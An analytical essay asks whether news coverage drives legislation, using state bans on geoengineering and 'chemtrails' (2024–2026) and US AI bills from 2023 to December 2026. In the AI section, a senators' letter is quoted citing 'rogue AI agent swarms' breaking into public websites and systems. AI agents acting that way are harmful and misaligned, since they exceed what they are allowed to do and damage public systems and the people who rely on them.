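In 2024, Tennessee became the first state to ban geoengineering. The Senate passed the bill 25 to 6 on 18 March, and the governor signed it on 11 April, according to LegiScan's *TN SB2691*. The text does not mention "chemtrails", but State Affairs' *Clear skies ahead?* (2024) reported that its sponsors privately said it was meant to stop them. Some lawmakers were open about it. One representative told a hearing that people began seeing chemtrails when jets were invented, according to Swann's *A Tennessee bill doesn't prove 'chemtrails' are real* (2024). A senator said his wife had worried about the subject for perhaps ten years, The Washington Times (2024) reported.

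The belief therefore predates the bill by many years, during which most established news outlets debunked it, so something else must explain why the ban came in 2024. One possible explanation is a research plan on reflecting sunlight that the White House published in June 2023 at Congress's request. When legislators asked who was modifying the weather over Tennessee, Denise Sibley, a supporter of the bill, pointed to that plan. It proposed no federal action, but it gave her an official source to cite. Her appearance also shows the witness route working badly, since she was an internal medicine doctor testifying about the atmosphere.

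The bill then generated its own coverage. Swann found people on social media citing the Senate's vote as proof that chemtrails were real. A researcher who counted such posts and the later bills in other states might conclude that the posts caused the bills, even though the first bill had caused many of the posts.

Florida and Louisiana passed bans in 2025. Hester and Segall (2026), in *The Case Against Blanket Bans*, count 133 bills in 38 states since 2023 against reflecting sunlight, modifying the weather, or both. They argue for permits instead of bans, and they attribute part of the movement to anti-vaccination groups that coordinated campaigns in several states. Those campaigns are a strong alternative to news coverage as an explanation for the legislation. Hiar (2026), in *How a conspiracy-fueled campaign could turn Republicans against weather modification*, reports that a newer group,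 The GeoFight, uses lawsuits, podcasts and social media to turn people against the technology. Hiar dates the group's start to February 2026, so it can't have caused the earlier bans.

Party control doesn't explain the results on its own. All three states had Republican legislatures, but so did Wyoming, where the House rejected a similar bill by 38 votes to 24 in February 2026 (Wyoming Public Media, 2026). Wyoming has a cloud-seeding programme, which releases particles into clouds to produce more rain or snow, and a broad ban could have threatened it. Florida had no such programme, and its environment department had not received an application to modify the weather in 68 years. Bans may pass more easily where nobody is doing what they forbid, though plenty of states without cloud-seeding programmes have rejected them too. The Federation of American Scientists' *Conspiracy Theories Are Not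 a Good Reason to Ban Geoengineering Research*, which also opposes the bans, reports that only one of 70 bills became law in the 2026 sessions.

In the summer of 2026, a company called Rainmaker tested cloud seeding near Homer, Alaska, without most residents knowing. Local reporters covered the complaints in September, and on 20 October the Kenai Peninsula Borough passed a law requiring permits. This account comes from the Federation of American Scientists' *Climate Permitting Works* (2026) by Craig Segall, who helped write the model law that he says the borough's ordinance resembles. The coverage probably helped, but residents had a real event to complain about, and the borough might have acted without any press.

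The website SRM360's *US proposals to ban solar geoengineering* tracks each state's latest bill, its status and its sponsor's party. Researchers could combine those records with local news, podcast transcripts and lobbying registers. They could also compare the bills' wording. If bills in distant states share unusual phrases with a campaign group's template, the group probably drove them. If the wording differs and the bills follow local stories, coverage is a better explanation.

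### AI, from the extinction statement to December 2026

On 30 March 2023, the day after TIME published Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay, a Fox News reporter at a White House briefing quoted its prediction that everyone would die. People in the room laughed, and nothing in particular followed.

The extinction statement followed two months later, on 30 May. Britain announced an international summit on AI safety on 7 June, and in October President Joe Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. The statement could have influenced both decisions, but executives who signed it also had direct access to the two governments. OpenAI's Sam Altman had testified to the Senate on 16 May, and the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had met him and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May. All three signed the statement. Officials had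 also been able to try ChatGPT for six months. The minutes of the meetings would show whether ministers were already planning a summit before the statement appeared.

Trump reversed the American policy after winning the election, revoking Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025. Experts had not withdrawn their warnings, and the news was still reporting them.

Congress offers a better test because its bills have exact dates. In September 2026, several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI publicly warned that their companies' products could threaten humanity's existence. Within a week, members of both parties were promoting AI bills, and Solender (2026) wrote in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that the warnings had "breathed new life" into existing proposals. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had introduced their Senate bill to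 test advanced models a year earlier. The FRONTIER Act, which would require independent audits and incident reports, dates from 23 July, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The September coverage can't have caused either bill, though it may have won them more attention.

In a letter asking for a vote, Hawley and Blumenthal wrote that "rogue AI agent swarms" breaking into public websites and systems had removed doubts about the danger. By their account, new capabilities and actual incidents mattered more than predictions. But politicians may cite whatever evidence will persuade their colleagues, most of whom would have learned about the incidents from the news.

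The immediate effect on legislation was small. Speaker Mike Johnson called the fears overstated and Trump called them a hoax. According to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), several senators said that Republicans did not discuss AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch that week. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor. The coverage had produced letters, speeches and a new caucus, roughly what one would expect from the research on European parliaments.

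By 4 December there were three stronger proposals, none of them law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare them in *The strongest AI bills yet*, written for Transformer, the Tarbell Center's publication. Each would let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release. The revised FRONTIER Act drops the July version's three-year override of state laws on AI development.

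Coverage might explain that last change, but the midterm elections are a simpler explanation. Democrats were due to take control of Congress in January, and Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored the July version, had not formally joined the new one. Lori Trahan, the Democrat now leading it, no longer needed to include the override to keep his support, and some Democrats and safety advocates had disliked it from the start. Campaign groups on both sides had also spent heavily. Trahan wrote that voters were asking for safeguards, and the Republican Nathaniel Moran urged his party to answer voters' worries. Their statements are consistent with coverage influencing policymakers through voters, but voters were also reacting to data centres and the job market.

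In early December, the White House's new AI task force gave developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors, less than three months after Trump had called the danger a hoax. The public record doesn't show whether officials were responding to news coverage, the incidents or private briefings.

Dated drafts of the bills would show when each clause appeared, and lobbying reports would show which companies and campaigners had contacted Congress by then. Offices could also release counts of calls and letters about AI, without names. If those counts rose before members changed position, that would support the idea that coverage influences members through voters.

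Researchers could get a firmer answer by repeating King and colleagues' experiment with randomly timed news stories, but counting legislators' statements, hearing invitations and new bills instead of Twitter posts. The experiment would work better in state legislatures, where dozens of chambers consider similar bills each year. Researchers could also use Eisensee and Strömberg's method to compare AI warnings published on quiet days with similar warnings that a hurricane or a war had pushed off the front page, but there have been too few major warnings so far for a good comparison.
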